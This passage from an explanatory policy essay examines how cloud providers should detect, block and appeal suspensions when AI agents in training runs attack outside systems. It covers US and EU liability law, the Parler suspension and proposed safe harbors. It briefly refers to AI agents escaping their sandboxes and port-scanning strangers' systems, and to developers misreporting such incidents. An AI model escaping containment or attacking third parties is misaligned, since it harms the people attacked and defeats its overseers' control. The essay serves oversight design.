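Suspension can also prevent a customer from finding out what caused the alert. In a forum post titled *Urgent GCP project suspended for resource hijacking* (2026), a Google Cloud customer described being locked out of the logs and access controls needed to identify a stolen key. Yet Google Cloud asks customers who appeal to explain what caused the problem and how they fixed it. The ROME team matched its provider's alerts with its agent's commands, which a locked-out AI developer couldn't do. Providers could solve this by giving suspended customers read-only access to their logs.

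Google has told customers to expect an answer to most appeals within two business days. For the customer in the night scan, 48 idle hours would cost $144,000. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a project suspended for more than nine months is marked for deletion, so the evidence can also eventually be lost if the dispute isn't resolved.

Attackers can also exploit automatic suspension. Trotter argues in *Google Intrusion Detection Problems* that anyone who hacked one server could take a whole company offline by launching obvious attacks from that server. Trotter was writing as an angry customer, but the argument is sound, and an agent could cause the same outage by accident. This risk is a good reason to block particular machines before suspending an account.

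When a provider suspends a small customer by mistake, the customer bears most of the cost. AWS, for example, can charge fees during a suspension, excludes liability for lost profits and generally limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If CoreWeave suspended OpenAI by mistake, it would risk breaching its contract and losing a huge account. Providers therefore have reason to be too quick to suspend a university group and too slow to restrain a leading developer, even without the conflicts of interest that come from owning shares in a customer.

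A developer that expects its account to be suspended if it answers honestly may claim that the scan was a planned exercise. A provider could encourage honesty by promising not to suspend a customer for a first accident if the customer stops the traffic promptly and explains what happened.

### When US law blames the service

American courts rarely hold a company liable for its customers' wrongs just because it provided them with an ordinary service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their sites. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew the group used their services, but they could be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. The Court also saw no general duty to remove users after learning that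 they were using a service illegally. It left room for claims against a company that gave more direct help.

The Court went further in a copyright case on March 25, 2026. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers accused of piracy. A monitoring firm had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in about two years, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

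The Court reversed it. A provider contributes to infringement only if it intends to, and intent can be proved only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). "Mere knowledge" isn't enough, says the opinion, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result, as Schmitz notes in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2026).

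Neither ruling settles what happens when an AI agent breaks into a company. The victim would probably sue for negligence or under computer-crime laws, which mostly cover intentional break-ins. If the agent escaped by accident, the provider may not have assisted any intentional wrong. Negligence claims against hosts have also had little success. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), a federal appeals court rejected claims against a company that hosted websites selling secretly filmed videos of college athletes, partly because it found no duty to protect strangers from the company's customers.

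A provider that knew which machine was attacking a hospital, and kept it running for the rental income, would be in a worse legal position than Cox or Twitter. It is hard to say how much worse, because no court has decided such a case.

### Does looking create liability?

Companies once had good reason to fear that it did. In 1991, a federal court ruled that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter it hadn't reviewed. Four years later, a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of users' posts, largely because Prodigy moderated them. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from most claims over what their users post and separately protects them when they remove objectionable material in good faith.

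After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, an American provider has less reason to avoid looking, because knowing about a customer's wrongdoing will rarely be enough to make it liable. Knowledge is riskier in Europe, where a host can lose its protection from liability under the Digital Services Act if it learns of illegal activity and doesn't act quickly. A host doesn't lose that protection just by investigating voluntarily and in good faith, but what it discovers can still count as knowledge.

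Some lawmakers might want to offer a safe harbor, which protects companies from lawsuits if they follow certain rules. American copyright law has had one since 1998. Among other conditions, providers must cut off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and Google Cloud says in its terms that it cuts them off for this reason. Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v. Sony Means* says the safe harbor only gives providers defenses, so failing to qualify doesn't make a provider liable. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* expects most providers to keep following the rules for extra protection.

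A safe harbor is a weak incentive, though, if the company would probably win in court anyway. Protecting cloud providers from lawsuits by an AI agent's victims might therefore lead to little extra monitoring. Providers have more to fear from their own customers, who could sue if a training run was blocked by mistake.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits for monitoring their systems and sharing signs of an attack, including suspicious scanning, but not from lawsuits for blocking traffic. It also specified that receiving a warning created no duty to act. The law was temporary and lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it.

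A more useful safe harbor would protect a provider that briefly blocks an apparent attack, keeps a record of its evidence and promptly gives the customer its reasons. Congress could make this protection override contracts like OpenAI's. The safe harbor shouldn't protect a provider that blocks a rival to gain an advantage. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't shield a security company from claims that it had blocked a competitor's software for that reason.

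### Reasons, appeals and the Parler case

The Digital Services Act gives customers more procedural rights than American law does. When a host restricts a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must give specific reasons, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. Hosts must also let people report illegal content, and they must tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

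However, only online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, must run an internal appeals system and take part in out-of-court settlement. Ordinary cloud rental generally doesn't count as an online platform. A European AI developer could therefore get reasons for a suspension but have to go to court if the provider wouldn't reconsider. Even the right to reasons is uncertain in the night-scan case, because that right covers restrictions on "information" supplied by the customer, and a port scan is more like conduct.

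Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, shows how such a dispute can unfold without those rules. Over several weeks, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it said encouraged violence. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS announced that it would suspend Parler's account late the next day. It argued that Parler had no effective process for removing such posts. It also promised to preserve Parler's data and help the company move to other servers.

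Parler sued on January 11. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, and that Amazon was favoring Twitter, another AWS customer, which carried similar posts. Amazon replied that the contract also let it suspend service immediately, and that it didn't host Twitter's feed. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found very little evidence of a conspiracy with Twitter, and noted that Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules. Parler came back online with another host in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension.

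Ten days is quick for a court but a long time to pause a training run. A developer would need an answer within hours, from someone at the provider who hadn't made the original decision. The facts might be easier to establish than in Parler's case, because network records can show whether a machine scanned strangers' systems. But the provider and developer could still disagree about whether the sandbox had been fixed well enough to resume training, as Amazon and Parler disagreed about moderation.

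### What each side could accept

Supporters of existing abuse detection would probably be satisfied with an alert that gives exact times, a customer contact who answers at night, and a temporary block if an attack on third parties continues. The customer could do the investigating, and none of this would require a new law.

Supporters of a legal duty would consider voluntary warnings inadequate. At a minimum, they would want providers to keep records of serious alerts and report confirmed break-ins to a government, in addition to the customer reports required by know-your-customer rules. They would also want a regulator with the power to order an emergency block, since the agreement between CoreWeave and OpenAI already makes an exception for binding demands from regulators. It's unclear which American agency could issue such an order in the middle of the night.

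People who want to keep providers out of customers' work could accept a provider blocking an attack if nobody reads the customer's files and the block expires after, say, 24 hours unless a person renews it. They would insist that the provider explain the block to the customer and hear any appeal promptly. They could let the provider warn a victim without naming the customer, but would oppose routine reports to the government.

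People who would leave detection to developers could accept the same warnings and a duty to answer them. They would want the developer to decide whether to pause the run, and the provider to block traffic only if the developer can't be reached or the attack continues after the developer replies. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff answered a scanning alert and let the run continue, so this position also needs a rule for developers who respond promptly but make the wrong decision. The simplest rule would require a second person, from outside the training team, to approve any decision to continue the run.
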